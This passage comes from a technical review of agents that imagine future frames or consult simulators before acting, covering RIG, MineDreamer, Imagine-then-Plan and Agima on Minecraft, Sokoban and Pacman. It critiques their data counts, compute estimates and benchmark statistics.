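The rollouts are also very short. Each step is one frame, and Minecraft runs at 20 frames per second, so five steps cover a quarter of a second if an imagined step lasts as long as a real one. That is long enough to show whether a blow lands or the next stretch of ground is missing, but too short to show the result of digging a tunnel or choosing a different forest. Any benefit from the imagined frames should therefore come from better aim and fewer wasted actions, which add up when an agent repeats a simple task for 3,000 frames.

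### What the 111 hours leave out

Zhao and colleagues say that RIG needed 111 hours of data, 17 times less than the roughly 2,000 hours used to train earlier Minecraft agents. Of the 111 hours, 42 are human play and 69 come from the later stages. This total includes only the final training data, not the data used to train the models that helped produce it, mainly STEVE-1 and GPT-4o.

STEVE-1 is a forward policy that follows short written instructions. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built it by adapting VPT, the OpenAI agent that copies human play. They cut recordings into stretches and treated the end of each stretch as the player's goal, so the network learned which actions lead to which results. During play, a small additional network converts the written instruction into a vector that represents a short video of the goal, and the policy acts to reach that goal.

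The adaptation used 54 million frames, about 750 hours of play, and cost $60 in computing. It was cheap because VPT had already learned from 70,000 hours of online video. OpenAI labeled the actions in those videos using a model it had trained on recordings of paid players (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022).

The 2,000 hours that Zhao and colleagues cite for the earlier agents cover only the recordings from paid players and leave out most of those agents' training data. RIG's count omits even more. STEVE-1 generated all of S1 and the better attempts in S3, so RIG indirectly depends on everything STEVE-1 was trained on. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning and the corrections, and Janus had already been trained on text and images.

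Zhao and colleagues note that RIG reuses none of STEVE-1's weights or original training data. Their result is good evidence that a network can learn Minecraft from fairly few examples supplied by a capable agent, but weak evidence that reasoning and imagination reduce the total data needed by a factor of 17.

STEVE-1 is also hard to use as a fixed baseline because its performance depends on the wording of the instruction. It collected an average of 9.2 blocks when told to "get dirt", but 26.7 when given a longer instruction that repeated the request in several ways.

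### MineDreamer: a picture of the goal

MineDreamer (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Minecraft agent, also generates images during play but uses them differently. It combines three separate parts. An image generator, guided by a vision-language model, takes the current frame and the instruction and draws a later moment in the task. A second network converts that picture, the current frame and the instruction into a vector. A controller with STEVE-1's weights uses the vector to choose keyboard and mouse actions.

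MineDreamer's picture shows what progress on the task would look like, not what a particular action would do. MineDreamer generates the picture before proposing any action, so it has no action to review, and the picture is a goal for a forward policy rather than a rollout. Its advantage over STEVE-1 is that the goal fits the current scene. STEVE-1 computes its goal from the instruction alone and keeps it for the whole task.

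The image generator learned from 500,000 pairs of frames with instructions. If the second frame in every pair had shown a finished task, the generator might have learned to paste the result into any scene, such as a broken dirt block into an empty sky. Zhou and colleagues therefore included many intermediate moments, as well as moments after a task was complete so that the generator would learn to start the next repetition.

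MineDreamer collected about 1.4 times as much wood as STEVE-1 and 2.1 times as much dirt. On a harder task, the agent started with a diamond pickaxe and had to dig down and find diamonds within ten minutes. MineDreamer succeeded in 10% of games and STEVE-1 in none. Zhou and colleagues also tested what the pictures contribute:

| Source of the goal picture | Wood | Dirt |
|---|---|---|
| New picture every 25 frames | 24.3 | 65.2 |
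| Simpler image generator | 22.9 | 59.5 |
| First picture kept throughout | 18.7 | 53.5 |
| Random noise | 2.7 | 10.9 |

The picture's content clearly matters, since noise ruined the agent's play. But noise is a harsh comparison, because the controller has learned to follow whatever goal it receives. Updating the picture regularly mattered less, since the agent kept about 80% of its performance with only the first picture. A better image generator helped only slightly. Each result is an average of only ten games.

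MineDreamer and RIG were both tested on bare-handed collection over 3,000 frames, starting in favorable terrain, so their results are roughly comparable:

| Agent | Wood | Dirt |
|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1, as tested by Zhou and colleagues | about 17 | about 31 |
| MineDreamer | 24.3 | 65.2 |
| RIG-basic | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| RIG-lookahead | 28.3 | 74.8 |

On these two tasks, RIG-lookahead is only about 15% ahead of MineDreamer, and RIG-basic is behind it. RIG's much higher headline figures, 101.1 and 246.6 items, come from games with iron tools.

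RIG-lookahead also collected more than twice as much dirt as STEVE-1, which supplied its corrections. Copying STEVE-1 wouldn't produce that result, but lookahead may not explain it. S3 takes STEVE-1's actions only where they beat RIG-basic's, so the policy could combine the strengths of both and outperform either one without lookahead.

### Operations per action

Zhao and colleagues estimate how many arithmetic operations each agent needs to choose one action:

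| Agent | Operations per action |
|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| RIG, reasoning and action only | 2 × 10¹² |
| RIG, with one predicted frame | 6.38 × 10¹² |
| MineDreamer | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

A RIG step takes about 3 times as much computation when RIG generates a frame. With the frame, RIG needs about 106 times as many operations as STEVE-1, and MineDreamer needs about 47 times as many as RIG.

The gap in computation between RIG and MineDreamer is probably much smaller in practice. MineDreamer uses nearly all of its operations to generate images, which it does only once every 25 frames. If the figure of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations is for one image, MineDreamer averages about 1.2 × 10¹³ per frame, less than twice RIG's figure.

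RIG's own figure also seems to leave out most of the lookahead. The paper lists about 6 × 10¹² operations for both RIG-basic and RIG-lookahead, although the second can imagine several frames and then writes a review. A rough estimate is possible if each imagined step costs as much as a full step with a frame, and the review and final action cost as much as a step without one. For $n$ imagined steps, the total is then

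$$C(n) \approx (6.38\,n + 2) \times 10^{12}$$

| Imagined steps | Estimated operations per action | Multiple of the cost without images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹² | 1 |
| 1 | 8.4 × 10¹² | 4 |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 11 |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 17 |

By this estimate, the best bare-handed exploration result took about 17 times as much computation per action as RIG-basic and nearly three times as much as MineDreamer's average. Zhao and colleagues did not test RIG-basic with the same amount of computation, for example by generating several separate chains of reasoning and choosing the most common action.

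Speed is also a problem, because RIG generates its image tokens one at a time. To imagine five frames before taking one action, it must generate 2,880 image tokens. At the 20 frames per second that Hafner and colleagues give for Minecraft, imagining five steps before each action would require, by estimate, about 680 trillion operations per second. That is more than twice the theoretical maximum of an A100, the type of chip Zhao and colleagues used to train RIG.

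## Vision-language agents given a simulator they may consult

RIG was trained to imagine frames before acting. A general-purpose vision-language model has had no such training, but developers can give it a simulator as a tool and let it decide when to look ahead. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tried this with nine models, and most did slightly worse with the simulator than without it. In the game and control tasks the simulator was exact, so wrong predictions can't explain the result. Part of the explanation may be that simulations used up turns the agents needed for real moves. Other researchers have had better results by training an agent to use predictions, or by making it compare several candidate actions.

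### One choice per turn: act or simulate

At each turn the agent makes two choices:

$$(c_t, a_t) = A(T_t)$$

Here $T_t$ is the record of everything so far, $a_t$ is a sequence of up to three actions, and $c_t$ specifies whether they run in the real environment or the simulator. Simulated actions run in a copy of the current game, so the real game doesn't change, and the agent receives up to three images of what happened.

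Every simulation starts from the real position, so the agent can't continue an earlier one. If the limit of three actions also applies to simulations, the agent can't look more than three moves ahead. In the Sokoban position worked by hand earlier, three moves would be enough to expose the bad plan but not to complete the good one, which takes six.

Three of the four tasks (Sokoban, FrozenLake and Navigation) are the same kinds that DWELL practised on. In the fourth, PrimitiveSkill, the agent gives coordinates to a robot arm to move blocks. The published rates imply 64 games each of Sokoban and FrozenLake, 300 of Navigation and 256 of PrimitiveSkill.

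Qian and colleagues ran each model under three conditions. In the hidden condition, the prompt doesn't mention a simulator. In the optional condition, it describes the simulator and shows examples of its use. In the compulsory condition, it requires a simulation before every real move. Each agent played each case once per condition and had at most 15 turns.

### Small losses, and a great deal of noise

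These are the average success rates over the four tasks. The last column shows how often agents used the simulator at least once when it was optional:

| Model | Hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Episodes with a simulation (optional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 21% |
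| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 22% |

When models could choose whether to consult the simulator, six did worse than without it, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. Llama-4-Maverick consulted the simulator in nearly every episode, and its performance fell the most. Requiring models to use the simulator lowered every model's average further.

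GPT-5 had the best results with optional access to the simulator. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.89 in FrozenLake and from 0.06 to 0.14 in Sokoban. These gains barely affect its average because the two games make up less than a fifth of the cases.

These differences could also be due to chance. In FrozenLake, GPT-5 won 12 games only with access to the simulator and 4 only without it. If access made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. For Sokoban's 8-to-3 split, the figure is about 23%. GPT-5 ran simulations in only 13 of the FrozenLake games, but the outcome changed in 16, so at least three outcomes changed without any simulation.

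This background variation can be large. In Navigation, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only one of 300 episodes, yet 93 outcomes differed between the two conditions, 46 for the better and 47 for the worse. Chance or the different prompt caused nearly all of these differences. Qian and colleagues count such cases as the simulator "helps" or "hurts", so those counts are weak evidence about the simulator's effect.

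A copy-model control, with the same prompt but a simulator that always returns the current image, would help separate the predictions' effect from the prompt's.

### Simulations used up the agents' turns

In the published algorithm, a simulation takes one of the 15 turns, just as a real move does. Under compulsory use, some agents therefore had almost no turns left in which to act. These are averages per episode of Navigation:

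| Model | Turns, hidden | Turns, compulsory | Simulations among them | Turns left for real moves | Success, hidden → compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.9 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 0.7 | 0.26 → 0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.0 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 1.3 | 0.66 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 12.7 | 14.5 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 0.31 → 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 0.74 → 0.58 |

GPT-4o-mini averaged less than one real move per episode, so it could hardly have succeeded however well it understood the simulations. A shortage of real moves probably also hurt Maverick in the optional condition, where it had about eight turns left for them in Navigation instead of nearly thirteen. In Qian and colleagues' figures, GPT-5-mini's average episode across all tasks grows from 7.2 turns to 13.3 when simulation is compulsory, although they report no meaningful difference in episode length between conditions.

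The limit matters less in FrozenLake because the game is short, and GPT-5 did best of all there under compulsory use, at 0.91. But the limit doesn't explain every loss, since GPT-5's success in PrimitiveSkill fell from 0.19 to 0.09 even though it had more than nine turns left after its simulations.

Other designs don't penalize lookahead. *Tycho* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol for unfamiliar puzzle games, can use its tools freely, and only real actions count toward its score. Counting simulations toward a fixed turn limit would make sense if each one took as long as a real move, but a fair test of whether agents understand simulations would limit only the real moves.

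The prompts also described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", even in the tasks where it was always right. Qian and colleagues found that agents often discounted this output and became more confident in their initial beliefs, though some of that distrust may have come from the instructions.

### More calls, less success

Across all the tasks, episodes with more simulations succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues interpret repeated simulator calls mainly as a sign of unresolved confusion. This is plausible, but the correlation would appear even if simulations had no effect.

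If an agent runs a simulation every third turn and ignores the result, a game it wins in three turns contains one simulation, and a game it still hasn't won after fifteen turns contains five. The failed games contain more simulations only because they last longer. Hard positions could also lead to more simulations in failed games, since an agent has more reason to look ahead when it doesn't know what to do.

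Differences between models add to the pattern when all episodes are pooled. With optional access, GPT-4o-mini averaged 2.5 simulations per episode and GPT-5 averaged 0.4, but GPT-4o-mini was also a much weaker player without the simulator. To measure the effect of additional simulations, researchers would have to randomly vary their number in the same positions while keeping the number of real moves fixed. The compulsory condition forces extra simulations but also leaves fewer real moves.

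### Wrong questions, misread answers and endless replanning

Qian and colleagues reviewed 60 cases by hand and sorted the failures into types, which fall into three groups. The earlier Sokoban position can illustrate each group.

An agent can choose the wrong actions to simulate. If it simulates only the first push up, it receives a correct image of the box next to the target, but the image doesn't show that the box is already stuck. Agents tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. This is especially risky when the guess is wrong but its first result looks good.

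The agent can also misread the simulator's output. It might simulate both pushes, see the box in the dead end, and not recognize that the game is lost.

In the third group, the agent gets useful answers but doesn't settle on a plan. It simulates one route, then another, then the first again, until its turns run out. Loops and excessive planning were common in the game and control tasks.

GPT-4o then labeled the rest of the cases by comparing each agent's play with and without the simulator. Its main label matched the human one in 49 of the 60 cases, which is reasonable agreement. But GPT-4o had to name a cause for every changed outcome, apparently even when the agent had not run a simulation. The types are therefore more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a measure of how often each problem occurs.

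The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) cites the study as a warning that giving agents a simulator isn't enough. The results support that claim for these models and prompts, but they are weaker evidence that the models couldn't have benefited from a simulator under different rules.

### Can agents learn to use a simulator?

Better prompting didn't seem to help much. When Qian and colleagues simplified the prompt and kept only examples that used the simulator, GPT-4o's simulator use in PrimitiveSkill rose from 12.9% to 13.7%, and GPT-5's fell slightly. Asking GPT-5 to write its own prediction without a simulator raised its FrozenLake success from 0.77 to 0.82, below the 0.89 it reached with optional simulator access.

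Qian and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 531 successful episodes from several tasks. Its success rate rose from 0.45 to 0.48 in FrozenLake, about two more wins in 64 games, and from 0 to 0.02 in Sokoban, about one more. These gains are too small to show that the training worked. But 531 examples are few, and copying successful episodes gives an agent little practice in deciding when a simulation is worth running. They recommend reinforcement learning to teach this, and another system, Agima, uses it to learn when to imagine another plan.

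*When and How Much to Imagine* (2026), which studies spatial reasoning from images rather than games, argues that generating imagined views for every question wastes computation and can mislead the model. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) trains a vision-language agent to work out which action explains the last change it observed, and then to predict the result of its next action.

### Imagine-then-Plan: learning how far to look ahead

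*Imagine-then-Plan* trains an agent to choose how far ahead to imagine at each step. The observations are text descriptions of a room or a web page, and the world model predicts the next description, so the results don't show whether the method would work with images.

The world model is Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on expert play and on the agent's own attempts. At each step the agent picks a horizon $K$ from zero up to a maximum of five in household tasks or eight in science experiments. The policy then reads a rollout of $K$ steps before it chooses a real action.

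Expert recordings show which action to take but not how far to look ahead, so the researchers construct labels for the horizon. For each recorded situation $s_t$ they try every horizon $k$ and keep the one that maximizes

$$\log p(a_t^* \mid s_t, \hat{\tau}_t^{(k)}) - \lambda k$$

where $a_t^*$ is the expert's action, $\hat{\tau}_t^{(k)}$ is a rollout of $k$ steps and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each imagined step. Suppose the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 30% with no rollout, 45% after one imagined step, 60% after two and 62% after three. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the scores are −1.20, −1.00, −0.91 and −1.08. The label is two, because the third step adds less than it costs.

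The agent learns to imitate both the expert's actions and these labels. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy and the choice of horizon together, with a penalty subtracted from the reward for every imagined step.

The labels may be flawed. The rollouts behind them follow the expert's actions, so a rollout of one or more steps may reveal the action the policy is supposed to find. In real play, the rollout starts from the policy's own proposal, which may be wrong. This could explain why, without the reinforcement stage, the agent did about as well as one that only imitates experts, solving 71.4% of household tasks.

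The researchers tested the method on household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and the use of software tools. These are the success rates in the first three when Qwen3-8B is also the policy:

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld, new variations | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy not trained on the tasks* | | | |
| ReAct (reasons in text, then acts) | 19.3% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
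| RAP (tree search with a language model) | 28.6% | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, prompted | 41.4% | 19.9% | 25.3% |
| *Policy trained on the tasks* | | | |
| Imitation of experts | 70.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| WKM (adds a model of task knowledge) | 79.3% | 47.7% | 61.2% |
| IWM (also learns to predict observations) | 82.1% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, trained | 88.6% | 57.0% | 68.1% |

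The prompted version uses an unchanged policy that chooses how far ahead to look by reasoning in text. Its world model was still trained on expert play in the same environment, which gives the agent an advantage over ReAct. The prompted agent did noticeably worse when the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the world model without this training.

The trained version came first in all three columns. Its lead over IWM on ALFWorld was smaller with other policies, at 2.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The test has 140 tasks, so a lead of 1.2 points is fewer than two tasks.

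Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains. Imagine-then-Plan solved 41.4% of ALFWorld tasks without training and 88.6% with it. Agents with a similar budget but no world model could propose several actions and choose among them, and the best of these solved 36.4% and 78.1%. The tables don't separate the effect of lookahead from that of reinforcement learning, because no baseline had the same reinforcement learning with its lookahead horizon held at zero.

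The evidence for an adaptive horizon is more direct. With a fixed horizon, success on ALFWorld peaked at three steps and declined at longer horizons as the predictions became less accurate. The adaptive agent succeeded more often than agents with fixed horizons and used fewer tokens than those with long ones. It also beat agents that chose their horizons at random, so varying the horizon doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

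Looking ahead made the agent slow. A typical decision took 14.2 seconds, of which 7.8 went to imagining, and one decision in twenty took more than 31.8 seconds. The system completed about 12 episodes per hour on two GPUs. Training the world model, collecting its data and training the policy took a modest total of about 62 GPU-hours.

### Newer models and newer tests

Qian and colleagues first published their results in January 2026, and all nine of their models date from 2025 or earlier. They left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. Much stronger models have come out since, so the success rates are out of date, and the model behavior that produced them may have changed too.

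Two studies from November 2026 give a more favorable picture of lookahead, though neither uses images. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, removed the choice of when to simulate. In ALFWorld, their agent reads a note about each candidate action, rates every candidate from 1 to 9 and takes the best. The researchers changed only the notes and checked 1,590 single decisions against the best possible action:

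| Note about each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true next observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True observations attached to the wrong actions | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |

All three models, including the small Llama model, made better choices when they read correct predictions. This suggests that the poor results with an exact simulator came at least partly from how the agents had to use it. Reading images may also be harder than reading text.

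The models' own predictions didn't improve single decisions because they were wrong in cases where accurate ones would have helped. In one case, Llama was already at a garbage can, and one possible action was to go to that same garbage can. Llama predicted that it would arrive and find the CD required for the task, and its rating of this useless move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, just above the best action's 7.34. Given the true result, "Nothing happens", it rated the move 5.04.

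Over whole episodes, however, Qwen's own predictions raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, even though two-thirds of the objects it imagined finding weren't there. True observations raised it about as much, to 88.8%. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place produced two-thirds of the gain from Qwen's predictions. Much of the benefit of imagining can therefore come from reminding the agent of what it already knows. RIG's written reviews may help in the same way.

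The other study, *DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested current models on planning a day of driving. It had eight agents, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, preview their plans in a copy of a simulated city before acting. The copy ran on forecasts, so it couldn't show unexpected crashes, but previewing still raised the average score from 34.6 to 48.2 out of 100. Opus 5.5 rose from 38.3 to 62.5. However, Opus had usually left home far too early without previews, and with them the share of appointments it kept on time fell from 95% to 77%.

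Compulsory simulation thus helped these agents, whereas it hurt all nine in the earlier study. The models are newer, but the tool also ranks the plans, so the agent has much less interpreting of rollouts to do. Hu and colleagues credit the rollouts themselves, based on tests that removed parts of the method. Measuring how much of the difference comes from better models would require testing these newer models with the older simulator and its 15-turn limit.

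## Agima: training one model to act, imagine and compare plans

Qian and colleagues gave a simulator to models that had never practiced with one, and most did slightly worse. *Train An Imaginative Agent*, published in October 2026, gives Agima that practice by training a single network to propose actions, draw what would happen, and judge its plans from the drawings. When Agima sees the real game only once every five actions, it succeeds far more often than a network from the same base that outputs only actions. But an agent that sees a real frame after every action does better than both, so in this comparison imagination mostly makes up for missing feedback. Puzzles with hidden traps give better evidence of lookahead, as does a reinforcement learning stage in which Agima learned when to imagine a second plan.

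Two of the four test environments, Sokoban and Pacman, resemble the games that I2A played in 2017. In Maze2D the agent walks to a goal, and in PushT it pushes a T-shaped object into a marked position.

### One network that reads its own drawings

Agima starts from BAGEL, an open model that reads and produces both text and images. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how BAGEL combines two transformers of about 7 billion parameters each. One handles text and interprets images, and the other generates images. Each token passes through only one of them, so 7 billion of the 14 billion parameters are active at a time. The two share attention in every layer, so the image-generating transformer can use what the other has already computed.

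BAGEL refines the whole frame from noise, as Dreamer 4 does, whereas RIG's network draws token by token. The finished frame then goes back into the model's input as both a compressed version that preserves detail and an encoding suited to recognizing its contents.

In its simplest form, Agima works like this:

1. It reads the real frame and the goal, and writes an action.
2. It draws the frame it expects to see next.
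3. It treats the drawing as the current frame and writes another action.
4. It continues until it has $K$ actions or writes STOP. The game then executes the actions and returns a new real frame.

The researchers used action chunks of $K$ = 1, 3, 5 and 10, and an unlimited setting in which Agima plans the whole game from the first frame.

*Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) had already used one model as both policy and world model. Agima's network also generates the decisions to extend a rollout, try an alternative or drop a plan, so training can change how it searches. I2A instead used a separate rollout policy to choose imagined actions, and MuZero relies on a tree-search program.

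BAGEL can't do this without training. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) asked several untrained models to solve puzzles by drawing the board after each move. BAGEL solved 13.3% of the easy Sokoban puzzles and 6.6% of the easy mazes when it was given the length of the shortest solution. When it had to decide when to stop, the rates fell to 0% and 5%.

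Under the original procedure, replacing BAGEL's drawings with true frames raised the rates only to 20% and 10%, and BAGEL still solved no medium or hard puzzles in either game. Better drawings would not have helped BAGEL much unless it also learned to use them.

### Three patterns of imagination

The researchers trained Agima on recordings of expert play, which they rearranged into three patterns. The earlier Sokoban position, where pushing the box up first loses the game, can illustrate all three.

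A linear rollout follows one plan, alternating actions and drawings. In that position, it would show the player walking around to the left of the box and pushing it right, continuing until the box reaches the target. Each drawing can influence only the actions after it, and the training examples contain no revised plans. Agima therefore picks the first action of every chunk much as a forward policy would. If that action is the fatal push up, a linear rollout has no step for revising it.

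In counterfactual branching, Agima pauses at a step of its plan, imagines a different action, rejects it and returns to the plan. To build the examples, the researchers searched expert Sokoban games for moments when the expert's push was safe but another legal push would leave a box permanently stuck against a wall. They inserted up to three of these bad pushes per game, each followed by the resulting frame and a rejection. About 27% of the games had no such moment and were left without branches.

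Each branch is one action long. In the example, the branch would show the box next to the target after the push up, and Agima would have to recognize from that one frame, which looks promising, that the box is stuck. In the training examples, the branch is always the mistake and the main plan is always right. These examples can teach Agima to recognize a lost position, but they never show a branch that improves the plan.

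In forward thinking, Agima compares two complete plans. In Sokoban, one plan is the expert's solution, and the other starts with a different push and continues with the best moves a search program can find. Agima learns to choose the plan that works, or the shorter one if both do. The researchers randomized the order so that Agima could not learn to always pick the second plan. In Pacman, the two plans begin with the same moves, but the alternative then heads for nearer food.

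In most of these comparisons, the choice of plan doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds. Both plans solve the puzzle in 79% of the Sokoban examples, and both succeed in 96.4% of the Pacman examples. In the other 3.6% of Pacman examples, the ghost catches the player in at least one plan.

### The training loss

The loss has one part for text, which includes the actions, and one for images. With the method BAGEL uses to draw, called rectified flow, it has the form

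$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid c_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(z_{j,s},\, s,\, c_j) - (z_j - n) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a text token, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are everything before the token or frame. The compressed true frame is $z_j$, $n$ is random noise, and $z_{j,s}$ mixes the two at signal level $s$, as in Dreamer 4. The network's output $v$ estimates the direction from the noise to the frame, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the image part. Dreamer 4's developers avoided this target because it produces errors in long videos, but Agima's rollouts are short, typically around twenty frames.

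Training took 5,000 steps of eight examples each. Throughout, the model predicted each frame from the true frames before it, but during play it has to continue from frames it generated itself. Its supervised training has no stage like RIG's last one to prepare it for errors in those frames.

### Playing five actions at a time

The researchers tested Agima on harder versions of the tasks it had trained on. The control, also trained from BAGEL, learned from the same kind of expert games but wrote only actions. Both agents saw a real frame once every five actions:

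| Environment | Training | Test | Actions only | With linear rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 11-by-11 mazes | Larger mazes | 23% | 40% |
| Sokoban | Two boxes | Four boxes | 2% | 40% |
| Pacman | 9-by-9 grid, 8 food pellets | 12-by-12 grid, 12 pellets, ghost starts closer | 1% | 37% |
| PushT | Object starts near the center | Object starts farther out | 1% | 18% |

The gaps are large, and more frequent observation can't explain them because the chunks match. But the control has a very hard task, since it must write five moves from one picture while tracking every box, or a ghost that reacts to each step. Agima can get the new positions from the last image it generated.

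A reference agent that received a real frame after every action succeeded 84%, 62%, 47% and 42% of the time in the four environments. The lowest of these figures is higher than Agima's best result with five-action chunks. Averaged over the environments, success was about 7% for the action-only agent, 34% for Agima and 59% for the reference agent, so imagination closed roughly half of the gap between the action-only and reference agents.

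For a linear rollout, the reference agent's score is also roughly the upper limit on what better drawings could achieve. In Sokoban, for instance, the whole board is visible and each action has only one possible result, so a perfect drawing would match the next real frame. The result is useful for agents that can't observe often, perhaps because their camera or network is slow. It is only weak evidence about agents that can look at the board after every move, because the paper has no action-only agent in that setting and so doesn't show whether imagining the next frame would help when the real one is about to arrive.

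Maze2D is also an exception to the general pattern. The action-only agent did least badly there, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that produces no images, solved 85% of the mazes with three-action chunks, slightly above all four of the reference agent's scores. Qwen3-VL-8B starts from a different base, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating images. But only the agent moves in a maze, and a network can track one position without generating an image.

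### What the drawings contribute

Agima's imagined frames might help because they show the right board. They might also help because they break a plan into steps and give the network more computation per action. *Train An Imaginative Agent* replaces the frames with blank, stale or true ones, and each replacement helps test a different explanation.

Blank frames keep the sequence of steps but remove the pictures. If success fell, extra steps alone could not explain Agima's advantage. The drop might overstate the pictures' value, though, because the network never saw blank frames in training. A stale frame looks normal but no longer matches the moves, much like the frames in I2A's copy-model control. Worse play with stale frames would show that the agent relies on what the pictures contain. True frames remove only prediction errors, so the improvement measures how much those errors reduce performance.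 An agent with true frames has about the same information as the reference agent, whose scores suggest that the reduction is considerable.

Zhu and colleagues ran similar replacements on Qwen3.6-Plus, a model without this training, and their results show why blank and misleading pictures need separate tests. The model solved 70% of easy mazes by reasoning in text alone. When it worked step by step and received an image of noise after each action, it solved 61.6%. With pictures of other mazes it solved only 35%, so plausible but wrong images did far more harm than meaningless ones. With true frames it solved 50%, which was still below its result with text alone.

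None of these replacements can show whether a drawing works better than a written description of the board. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with simpler puzzles in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*. They also started from BAGEL and used nearly the same loss. One version drew intermediate boards as it reasoned, another wrote out the coordinates, and a third reasoned in text with the coordinates masked. Drawing did not notably improve results in one-box Sokoban or 5-by-5 mazes, and in the mazes the version with masked coordinates did slightly better.

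Wu and colleagues could nevertheless read the hidden coordinates from that version's internal activity with almost perfect accuracy, so it had learned to track its position without writing or drawing it. Drawings did help in tasks where a complete description in words is difficult, such as working out where the holes are in a sheet of folded paper.

Agima's action-only control writes no reasoning, so an agent that describes each predicted board in text might gain some of the same advantage over it. The researchers cite VAGEN, which predicts the next state in words and also plays Sokoban, but the paper has no text-reasoning control trained from the same base. Agima's puzzles are harder to track than one-box Sokoban. An agent must track four boxes and the player in Sokoban, and the player, the ghost and the remaining food in Pacman. Drawings may well have a greater advantage over text in these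 puzzles, but the comparison with an action-only agent can't establish that.

### Puzzles built around a tempting mistake

To test lookahead more directly, the researchers made puzzles in which a reasonable-looking move loses the game. Sokoban Deadlock levels contain legal pushes whose harm appears only later. Structural Fork levels offer several legal choices, some of which lead to dead ends. Each set has 100 puzzles, and the agent must plan the entire solution from the first frame:

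| Puzzle set | Actions only | Agima, linear | Agima, branching | Agima, forward thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 2 boxes | 12% | 22% | 30% | 60% | 44% | 74% |
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 5% | 39% | 39% | 48% | 23% | 42% |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 1% | 27% | 32% | 24% | 17% | 19% |
| Fork, 2 boxes | 15% | 87% | 84% | 93% | 60% | 84% |
| Fork, 3 boxes | 2% | 34% | 39% | 46% | 20% | 34% |
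| Fork, 4 boxes | 1% | 22% | 32% | 22% | 12% | 7% |

All three versions of Agima were trained only on ordinary two-box puzzles. They all generate drawings and receive no feedback during the game, so comparing them comes closer to measuring how much it helps to examine alternatives.

Forward thinking raised success on two-box Deadlock from 22% to 60%, far too large a gain to be chance. It also helped with three boxes, but with four the linear version did about as well. A plausible reason is that four-box solutions are longer, so both candidate plans are more likely to contain errors, and comparing them can't produce a good plan if both are flawed.

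Branching improved results most on the four-box Fork puzzles, from 22% to 32%. With 100 puzzles per set, a ten-point difference is weak evidence at best, and the five-point gains elsewhere could easily be chance. On the Deadlock sets, the linear version did better with three boxes than with two, so the number of boxes may not be a reliable measure of difficulty.

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every version of Agima on two-box Deadlock. It also did slightly better than the linear version on three-box Deadlock and matched it on three-box Fork. GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well as the linear version on two-box Deadlock. With four boxes, all three versions of Agima beat both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

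Gemini and GPT are general-purpose models, while Agima was trained on thousands of expert games. Some of Gemini's and GPT's failures may also come from misreading the board. When Zhu and colleagues added a grid with coordinates to the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on medium Sokoban puzzles rose from 13.3% to 60%, without any imagined moves.

In the Pacman traps, eating the nearer food first leaves no way to win, while going for the farther food first does:

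| Grid and food | Actions only | Agima, linear | Agima, forward thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-by-8, 2 pellets | 3% | 7% | 40% | 16% | 1% |
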